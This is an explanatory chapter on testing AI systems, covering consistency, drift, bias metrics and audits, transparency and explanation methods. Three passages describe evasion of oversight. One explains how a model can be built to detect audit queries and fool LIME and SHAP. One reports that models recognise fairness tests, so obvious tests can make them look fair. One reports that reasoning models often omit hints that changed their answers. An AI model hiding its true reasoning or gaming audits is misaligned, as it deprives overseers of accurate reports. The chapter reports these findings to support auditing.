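Language models can also fail without an attacker. They usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. A small change in the question's wording can have the same effect. Testers measure this by asking each question several times and in several versions, then counting the questions the model gets right every time.

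Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, used 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. Within a family, the task stays the same but names, order or visual details change, and sometimes the correct answer changes as well. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If a model is right c times out of six, the metrics for that question are:

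- single-try accuracy = c ÷ 6
- chance that four tries are all right = C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four tries from the c correct ones. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83 per cent, but the chance that four tries are all correct is 5 ÷ 15, or 33 per cent. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for a family's four questions to get its score, which is the chance that all 16 tries are right. One wrong answer among a family's 24 lowers its score to 33 per cent, although single-try accuracy is still 96 per cent.

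The five best models answered correctly on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. When all 16 tries had to succeed, they averaged 86 per cent, from 80.5 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each try had an independent 3 per cent chance of failing, the average would have been about 61 per cent. It was higher because failures cluster in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question exposes the occasional failures, but the consistent ones may show up only when the tester changes the wording or the picture, since a model that failed one question in a family often answered the other three correctly every time.

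These rates do not apply to everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The questions were also slightly harder than the benchmark's name suggests. People working without calculators or other aids answered 90.8 per cent of the original versions correctly, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Each person tried a question only once, so there is no human figure for consistency.

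A model can also be consistent without being right. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) tested models that stand in for people in surveys. One of them, Scout, repeated its answers about 93 per cent of the time, but gave contradictory answers to about 21 per cent of personality questions with opposite meanings. Eight of the models gave consistent answers across rewordings every time, which is a fault in a simulated survey because people did so only about 85 per cent of the time.

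### Monitoring drift after release

Tests before release cannot cover conditions that arise later, so organisations also monitor a system in use. The cheapest method compares new inputs with old ones and needs no correct answers. A common metric is the population stability index:

index = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If paper applications rise from 20 to 40 per cent, the index is 0.2 × ln(2) + (−0.2) × ln(0.75), or about 0.20. By a common rule of thumb, values above 0.1 are worth investigating and those above 0.25 are large. The index measures how much the applications have changed, not how well the model handles them. It would stay at zero if the law changed but the applications did not. This is why Koshiyama and colleagues list the analysis of concept drift under level 4, where testers have the correct outcomes.

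Officers check only flagged applications, so the benefits office does not automatically learn the outcomes of the rest. If precision drops to 24 per cent, errors in applications may have become rarer, as in the earlier example, or the model may have become worse at finding them.

| Per 2,000 applications | Original test | Errors are rarer | Model finds fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications with an error | 200 | 100 | 200 |
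| Rightly flagged | 120 | 60 | 57 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 190 | 180 |
| Precision | 40% | 24% | 24% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 28.5% |
| Errors expected in 300 unflagged applications | 14 | 7 | 24 |

The officers' results on flagged applications look almost the same whether errors have become rarer or the model has deteriorated. To distinguish the two cases, the office can check a random sample of unflagged applications. In a sample of 300, officers would find about 7 errors in the first case and about 24 in the second. The office might then raise the threshold if errors have become rarer, or retrain the model if it has deteriorated.

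Retraining changes the model's parameters, so the earlier test results no longer describe the model in use. Overall performance can improve even if the model gets worse on some types of form. For example, a retrained model that finds 124 errors instead of 120 may still miss 10 that the old one found, and all 10 could be on paper forms. The office should therefore repeat the segment, corruption and attack tests as well as the overall measurement.

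A model can also change without any action by the organisation that uses it. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Changing a setting can also affect performance. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score fell from 92.4 to 74.3 per cent when the researchers reduced its reasoning effort. A test report should therefore record the exact version and settings. Results from attack tests can become outdated even if the version and settings stay the same, because attackers keep finding new methods.

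## Bias: are groups treated differently without good reason?

A model that still performs well when conditions change may serve some groups worse than others. People usually call this bias, but the word has several meanings. In everyday speech it means prejudice or favouritism. In statistics it is any error that tends in one direction, so a bathroom scale that always shows a kilo too much is biased. In discrimination law, the question is whether somebody suffered a disadvantage connected with a protected characteristic. US lawyers call it disparate treatment when a decision-maker treats people differently because of such a characteristic, and disparate impact when a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

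In AI risk management, bias usually means a systematic difference in how a system treats or serves groups or individuals that the task cannot justify. Testers can measure the difference, but no metric settles whether the task justifies it. If the benefits office's model overestimated everybody's chance of an error by five percentage points, it would be biased in the statistical sense but might treat all groups alike. Conversely, a model with accurate predictions could still have a disparate impact.

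The legal meaning of the same bias measurements can also change. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports that in 2026 the US Justice Department accused the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, of breaking civil rights law by issuing guidelines that pressured employers to make race-based decisions. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid unintended discrimination.

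### Four ways to compare groups

Testers have four main ways to look for bias:

- Selection rates: they compare the share of each group that the system selects. The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means equality.
- Error rates: they compare how often the system is wrong about people whose true situation is the same. Equal error rates require both equal false positive rates and equal recall.
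- Precision: they compare how often a flag is right in each group.
- Individual or counterfactual tests: they change only the protected characteristic, or a sign of it such as a name, and check whether the output changes.

Suppose the benefits office's 2,000 test applicants belong to two groups, A and B. Group B might be people with a migration background, whose treatment was one concern in the disputes over welfare models in Amsterdam and Rotterdam.

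| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Applications with an error | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Rightly flagged | 72 | 48 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 108 | 72 | 180 |
| Share flagged | 12% | 24% | 15% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 17.1% | 10% |

The office could truthfully publish that the model has the same precision and recall for both groups, or that applicants who made no mistake are more than twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A.

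### Why the model cannot pass every test

The unequal false positive rates follow from the equal precision and recall. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an identity that connects them. It depends on the base rate, written p, which is the share of a group's applications that contain an error. The base rate is 8 per cent in group A and 16 per cent in group B. For a group of n applicants, the steps are:

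1. The group has p × n applications with an error, and the model rightly flags recall × p × n of them.
2. Each right flag comes with (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong ones. At a precision of 40 per cent, that is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.
3. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the (1 − p) × n error-free applications gives the false positive rate, and n cancels out.

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × recall

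- Group A: 0.08 ÷ 0.92 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 7.8%
- Group B: 0.16 ÷ 0.84 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 17.1%

Only the first factor differs between the groups, which leads to an impossibility result. If two groups have different base rates and a model has the same precision in both, above 0 but below 100 per cent, then the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same recall. The conflict disappears if the base rates are the same or if the model never flags anyone wrongly. Chouldechova also cites a related proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that a score calibrated within each group generally cannot also give both groups the same average score among people who turn out positive and the same average among those who turn out negative.

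A different model could have equal error rates and the same overall results, with 300 flags of which 120 are right:

| | Equal precision: A | Equal precision: B | Equal error rates: A | Equal error rates: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 120 | 210 | 90 |
| Rightly flagged | 72 | 48 | 72 | 48 |
| Precision | 40% | 40% | 34% | 53% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 7.8% | 17.1% | 10% | 10% |

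The office could not turn the first model into the second just by setting a separate threshold for each group. A higher threshold for group B would remove wrong flags, but it would normally remove some of the 48 correct ones too. The second model also wrongly flags 30 more people in group A than the first does, so part of the equality comes from treating that group worse.

Which model is preferable depends on what a flag does to people. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and shows that if a high-risk label brings a fixed extra penalty, the gap in average penalty between innocent members of two groups equals that penalty times the gap in false positive rates. If a flag delays a payment by 20 days, error-free applicants wait an average of 1.6 extra days in group A and 3.4 in group B under the first model, and 2 days in both groups under the second.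 If a flag instead helps people, for instance because officers often find that an applicant should receive more money, unequal recall would be the bigger concern.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica and Northpointe used different metrics to assess COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS's error rates. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool's precision was about the same for Black and white defendants. Chouldechova checked the data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both claims were correct.

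In these data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. An earlier version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) gives the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as high-risk. Among those who did, it had missed 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants. With these figures, the identity gives a precision of about 62 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants.

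The different base rates made some imbalance unavoidable, but they do not explain all of it. With equal precision and recall, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants, but it was nearly twice as high. Equalising the overall rates might still have left gaps between similar defendants. Chouldechova found racial gaps in false positives even among defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had similar numbers of earlier offences. The base rates also measure recorded reoffending, so they could partly reflect whom the police watch more closely.

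### The four-fifths rule depends on what testers count

Selection rates need no labels, which makes them easier to compare than error rates. In US employment cases, a common rule of thumb is the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact. The benefits model fails or passes depending on the outcome counted:

- Ratio of flag rates: 12% ÷ 24% = 0.50
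- Ratio of rates of not being flagged: 76% ÷ 88% = 0.86

Employers normally count the favourable outcome, such as getting an interview. For the benefits model, the favourable outcome is not being flagged, and the model passes on that basis. But counting favourable outcomes makes the rule very lenient when the unfavourable outcome is rare. If a model flagged 1 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of another, the ratio of unflagged rates would be 0.91 (90 ÷ 99), although the second group would face ten times as many checks per person. Testers can avoid the ambiguity by reporting the flag rates along with both ratios.

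The rule also does not account for base rates. Even the alternative model with equal error rates would flag 14 per cent of group A and 18 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.78. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

### When the label is biased: the health-care cost algorithm

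Error rates and precision are informative only if the labels record what matters. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients with complex needs for extra care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, and because Black patients had less access to care, their costs understated their needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* calls this label bias and adds that white patients were more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

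An invented example shows how such an algorithm could look fair. Two patients are equally ill, but care for one costs $10,000 a year, while care for the other, who sees doctors less often, costs $7,000. An algorithm predicts both costs exactly and offers help to everyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000. Its cost predictions contain no errors for either patient's group, but the second patient gets no help.

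| Test | Would it have caught the problem? |
|---|---|
| Precision, error rates or calibration, with cost as the label | Probably not, because the algorithm could predict cost equally well for both groups |
| Selection-rate ratio | Not reliably, because a sicker group should be selected more often and a ratio near 1 could hide a shortfall |
| Counterfactual change of race | Not if race was not an input, because the prediction would stay the same |
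| Calibration against a direct measure of illness | Yes, because patients with the same score would differ in health |

Obermeyer and colleagues in effect applied the last of these tests, using signs of uncontrolled illness as the measure. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they also built a corrected algorithm that was fairer and more accurate. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

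### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City made the selection-rate ratio part of a legal requirement. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers may use automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The required metric, the impact ratio, is:

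impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool shortlists 24 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. For tools that give scores, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. They calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The law does not require employers to act on a low ratio, but other discrimination laws still apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

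A ratio near 1 is weak evidence that a tool is fair, and weaker evidence that it works well, because a tool that picked candidates at random would achieve it. The median can hide a gap at the top of the ranking, where employers choose whom to interview. Pooling can also hide gaps, and DCWP allows auditors to combine data from several employers and types of job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. A tool shortlists 50 men and 30 women for the first job, and 30 men and 50 women for the second. The ratio is 0.60 in each job but 1 in the pooled data. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law also leaves open how auditors gain access to a tool,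 what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

Few employers published audits in the law's first months. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Two employers could use the same tool and only one be covered, depending on how much weight each gives to its output. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

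The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers may have held back worse ones. In a companion study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it, and that many tools on the market fell below 0.8. A low ratio could help someone sue the employer, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The reports also omitted 20 per cent of the ratios because the group made up less than 2 per cent of the data, which mostly affected Indigenous people. The 2 per cent limit is a poor guide to whether a group is large enough to measure. It would let an auditor leave out a group of 1,900 people in a dataset of 100,000, but require a ratio for a group of 40 in a dataset of 2,000.

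The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the right department. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these potential problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and publication. DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violations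 beyond those raised in complaints.

That reluctance may be fading. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has since gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, and is paying attention to algorithmic decisions. More enforcement would probably lead to more published ratios, but it would not change what the ratio measures.

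### Testing language models in hiring

Employers can now use general-purpose language models to screen applications, and researchers test such models with counterfactual pairs. The method comes from experiments in which people send employers matching applications under different names. In one experiment, with more than 83,000 applications to US companies, distinctively Black names lowered the reply rate by 2.1 percentage points.

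Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models real job advertisements and pairs of invented candidates who differed only in name. The models answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers reveal a gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, the white-named candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443:

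gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 pairs = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a split. The test statistic here is (953 − 443 − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443), or about 186. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time.

Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points in Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias first overcorrected and then improved. That is plausible, but the trend includes only one older model.

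*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no clear demographic gaps in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. About two of the 36 planned comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for this. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 percentage points. The researchers also planted artificial disparities to test the method, which reliably detected large ones but not ones as small as those reported in earlier research.

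The form of the test mattered at least as much as the names. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four profiles that were identical except for the names, the models always ranked them equally. In 89 per cent of cases, the models described the request as a test of fairness or bias without being offered that answer. They did the same when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. An obvious test can therefore make a model look fair without showing how it would rank real applicants. In disguised tests, where the profiles also differed in quality, being listed first raised candidates by about a tenth of a rank, which was comparable to or larger than any demographic effect.

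In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models, most of them older, to estimate salaries while acting as a recruiter or a senior personnel expert. All five gave men higher average estimates in both roles, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent. But the male and female versions also described the candidates differently, with words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". When the researchers made the descriptions identical in 300 résumés, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as recruiters, but in only one of four acting as the senior expert. Part of the gap therefore came from wording that an employer might see as relevant to the job.

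A model could therefore invite slightly more women to interviews but suggest lower salaries for them. The prompt can also affect bias. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Vohra and Ravikiran used minimal prompts, so their result does not rule out such a gap in practice. An employer needs to test the exact model, prompt and type of output it plans to use.

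### Missing data on protected characteristics

Testers can compare groups only if they know who belongs to each one, and many organisations do not record this. Organisations can ask people to volunteer the information, but those who decline may differ from those who answer. If many people in group B declined, and the model flagged those people especially often, the remaining data would understate the gap. DCWP requires employers to publish the number of people in the unknown category, so readers at least know about the problem. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) lists data requirements and data reliability among the difficulties of building software for these audits.

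Another option is to infer group membership from names or addresses, which Local Law 144 forbids for its audits. Mistakes in the inference tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose software puts 20 per cent of each group at the benefits office into the other one, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the flags:

- Labelled A: 1,200 people from A and 100 from B, with 168 flags = 12.9%
- Labelled B: 400 people from B and 300 from A, with 132 flags = 18.9%

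The ratio of flag rates rises from 0.50 to almost 0.7, although the model and its flags are unchanged. If testers know how often the software is wrong about each group, they can correct for the errors, but to find out they need a sample of people whose group they know.

The New York rules allow test data when an employer has too few records of its own, but set no standards for creating that data. Counterfactual pairs do not require anyone's real characteristics either. The office could submit every application under two names, one common in each group, and count the flags that change. This would show whether the model reacts to names. Because both versions of an application would contain the same income, the test would miss a model that wrongly flags people with irregular incomes, even if most of those people belonged to group B.

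## Transparency: can it be measured?

Even after a test for bias, a flagged applicant doesn't know the reason for the flag, and the public doesn't know how the benefits office built the model. Transparency includes both, and testers need to separate:

- Disclosure: what an organisation publishes about a system, such as where its training data came from.
- Interpretability: how far a person can follow the model's workings directly.
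- Explanation: the reasons for a single output, such as one flag.

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) points out that the EU's AI Act treats explainability as a key principle but does not prescribe techniques for achieving it in audits, so auditors have to choose their own.

### Scoring what companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that many other products depend on. It used 100 indicators: 34 on resources such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. A company gets one point for each item it sufficiently discloses, such as how much computing power the final training run took.

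The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Twelve companies published results of capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much this overlap inflated the results.

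The two latest averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers added 55 indicators, made several others stricter and left only nine unchanged. But some companies did publish less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. According to Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit their own reports, down from 74 per cent.

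The researchers compiled reports for six companies that had not submitted one, and these scored about half as high as the reports other companies wrote themselves. Part of the gap may be because the information is hard to find. An AI agent found material that people had missed on an average of 13 indicators for each of these six companies, and people found material that the agent had missed on an average of eight. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4 per cent of the time, but both would also have given a zero if nobody had found the relevant document.

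The index scores what companies state, whether or not it is true, so a false figure for computing power could earn the same point as a correct one. In some cases, a company can get the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. If a similar index covered the benefits office, the office would get a point for publishing its model's precision, whether it gave the true 40 per cent or a false 60 per cent. An outsider would have to repeat the test to check the figure.

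Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) assesses how well 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. It describes progress as uneven and warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the assessment drew on more than 150 documents and covered four practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents.

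Releasing a model's parameters is not full disclosure either. DeepSeek and Alibaba both released theirs but scored only 32 and 26 on the index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### Can people follow the model's workings?

A model is interpretable if a person can work through it and arrive at the same output. OXREC, a tool for predicting reoffending, comes close because it has a short formula and only thirteen inputs. Testers can count a model's inputs, rules or steps, but these counts are only a rough guide to interpretability. For example, five inputs with names such as "var_17" may be harder to follow than ten familiar ones.

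A more direct test is to show people some cases and ask them to predict the model's output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* with models that estimated apartment prices. Participants predicted the output more accurately when the model had few inputs and they could see how it worked.

Nobody could understand a large neural network by reading its parameters. Researchers instead look for parts of the network that seem to represent a particular concept, change them, and check whether the output changes as expected. A successful test supports a claim about those parts but does not measure how much of the whole network people understand.

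Koshiyama and colleagues write that developers can choose an interpretable model at the start or add an explanation method such as SHAP or LIME afterwards. The benefits office could therefore first test whether a short list of rules finds nearly as many errors as its current model. If so, it may not need a separate explanation method.

### How SHAP and LIME work

SHAP and LIME are methods of feature attribution, which means estimating how much each input contributed to an output. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payout fairly among players. For one flagged application, the steps are:

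1. Start with the model's average output across many applications.
2. Reveal the application's fields one at a time and record how much each changes the output. Fill the fields that are still hidden with values from other applications.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the fields.
4. Average each field's changes.

Suppose the model used only two fields. It outputs a 10 per cent chance of an error on average, and 60 per cent for this application. Revealing only the irregular income would give 30 per cent, and only the paper form 20 per cent.

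| Order | Added by irregular income | Added by paper form |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 20 points (10% to 30%) | 30 points (30% to 60%) |
| Paper form first | 40 points (20% to 60%) | 10 points (10% to 20%) |
| Average | 30 points | 20 points |

The contributions add up to 50 points, the difference between the average output and this one. Twenty fields would have about a million combinations of revealed and hidden fields, so software often estimates the contributions from a sample of combinations.

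Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented LIME in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to these results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation, and they hold only for applications similar to the original.

Both methods describe how the model responds but don't explain why applicants make mistakes. Irregular income may add 30 points only because of which applicants officers checked in the past.

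### Testing an explanation

Fidelity measures how closely an explanation matches the model. If the explanation is a simpler substitute rule, testers can count how often the rule and the model give the same output. Like accuracy, this count can mislead when one output is much more common than the other. The benefits model leaves 1,700 of the 2,000 test applications unflagged, so the rule "never flag" matches it 85 per cent of the time without explaining why it flags the other 300.

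Suppose another rule flags everyone with an irregular income and more than one employer. It flags 300 applications, and the model also flags 210 of them.

| | "Never flag" | Income and employer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 2,000 applications | 85% | 91% |
| Agreement on the model's 300 flags | 0% | 70% |
| Kappa (agreement corrected for chance) | 0 | 0.65 |

Overall agreement differs by only six points, although one rule is useless and the other is fairly informative. Testers should therefore report fidelity separately for flagged and unflagged cases. Even high fidelity does not prove that the rule and the model use the same information. A rule based on postcodes could agree with a model based on income if people with similar incomes live in the same districts. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, since a faithful explanation has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

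Stability is how similar an explanation remains when testers repeat the method or change the input slightly. Because LIME makes its copies at random, two runs can give different reasons for the same flag. If each run lists five fields and three appear in both, the overlap is three out of seven distinct fields, or 43 per cent. An applicant could reasonably distrust such an explanation. However, a program that gave income as the reason for every flag would be perfectly stable but often wrong.

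In a deletion test, testers remove the fields that an explanation ranks as most important and see how much the output changes. Suppose they replace an application's top three fields with typical values, and the estimated chance of an error falls from 60 to 25 per cent. If replacing three random fields lowers it only to 52 per cent on average, the explanation has probably identified fields that matter. But the altered application may be unlike any real one, and the model may be reacting to the odd combination of values. Testers can avoid this by retraining the model without those fields, but they would then be testing a different model.

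Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. The researchers replaced the model's learned parameters with random ones and made the maps again. A map that explains what the model learned should then change greatly. But some widely used methods produced nearly the same maps. These mostly traced edges in the image, so they could look convincing without revealing anything about the model. Passing this check is only a minimum, since a map can depend on the parameters and still highlight the wrong areas.

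### Explanations that hide or expose a fault

These tests assume that nobody has built the model to defeat them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) showed how a developer could hide a model's use of a protected characteristic. Both methods query the model with artificial cases, many of which combine features in ways that real cases don't. The developer can add a program that recognises the artificial cases and sends them to a harmless model, while real people's cases go to a discriminatory one, so the explanation describes the harmless model.

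Repeating LIME or SHAP would not reveal the trick, and neither would a fidelity test on the same artificial cases. Testers would have a better chance of finding it if they compared the model's outputs for different groups of real applicants, or read the code that decides where each case goes. If a developer has a reason to hide discrimination, an explanation that shows no sign of it is therefore weak evidence that the model does not discriminate.

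Explanations can also reveal faults that a good test score hides. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined models that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many of the images of patients with the disease came from different sources than the images of patients without it. Saliency maps and other methods indicated that the models relied partly on marks outside the lungs, such as the letters that hospital staff add to show left and right. These marks helped identify where an image came from, and therefore whether the patient was likely to have COVID-19. The models did much worse on images from other hospitals.

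The saliency maps alone would not have proved this, because a highlighted letter might have had little effect on the prediction. They were convincing together with the drop in performance elsewhere. If a tester at the benefits office saw that a form's serial number contributed heavily to many flags, they could make a similar check by swapping serial numbers between applications and counting how many flags changed.

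### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

Language models can also write their own explanations. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. This text may leave out something that influenced the answer, and researchers test for such omissions by planting an influence they can track. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models whose parameters are public on 498 multiple-choice questions:

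1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Select the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers with the hint acknowledged ÷ all switched answers

The models switched 10,276 times in response to written hints and acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7 per cent. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate depended little on model size, but it did vary with the kind of hint.

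| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

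Some answers may have switched by chance, since adding any text can change a model's output. Those cases would make the reasoning look less faithful than it was.

People who see only the final answer learn much less. A rough keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. If the benefits office showed officers only such a model's final answer, they might never learn that a colleague's stray comment on the file had changed that answer.

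The acknowledgement rate also depends heavily on how researchers judge the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases:

- Searching for set phrases: 74.4 per cent acknowledged.
- Searching for phrases, then asking three language models about the remaining cases: 82.6 per cent.
- Asking one language model, Claude Sonnet 4, about every case: 69.7 per cent.

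The phrase search counted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A model might mention the professor's opinion, then give unrelated grounds for choosing the same answer. For the professor hint, the combined method found an acknowledgement in 97.3 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 53.9 per cent. The method also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method but seventh under Claude Sonnet 4. A buyer can therefore compare two vendors' figures only if both used the same hints and the same way of judging the reasoning.

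Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text cannot include everything that influenced an answer. In their main experiments with three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts failed the hint test. In one further test of those texts, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many set-ups, and the highest rate was 60 per cent. In those cases, the reasoning had affected the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

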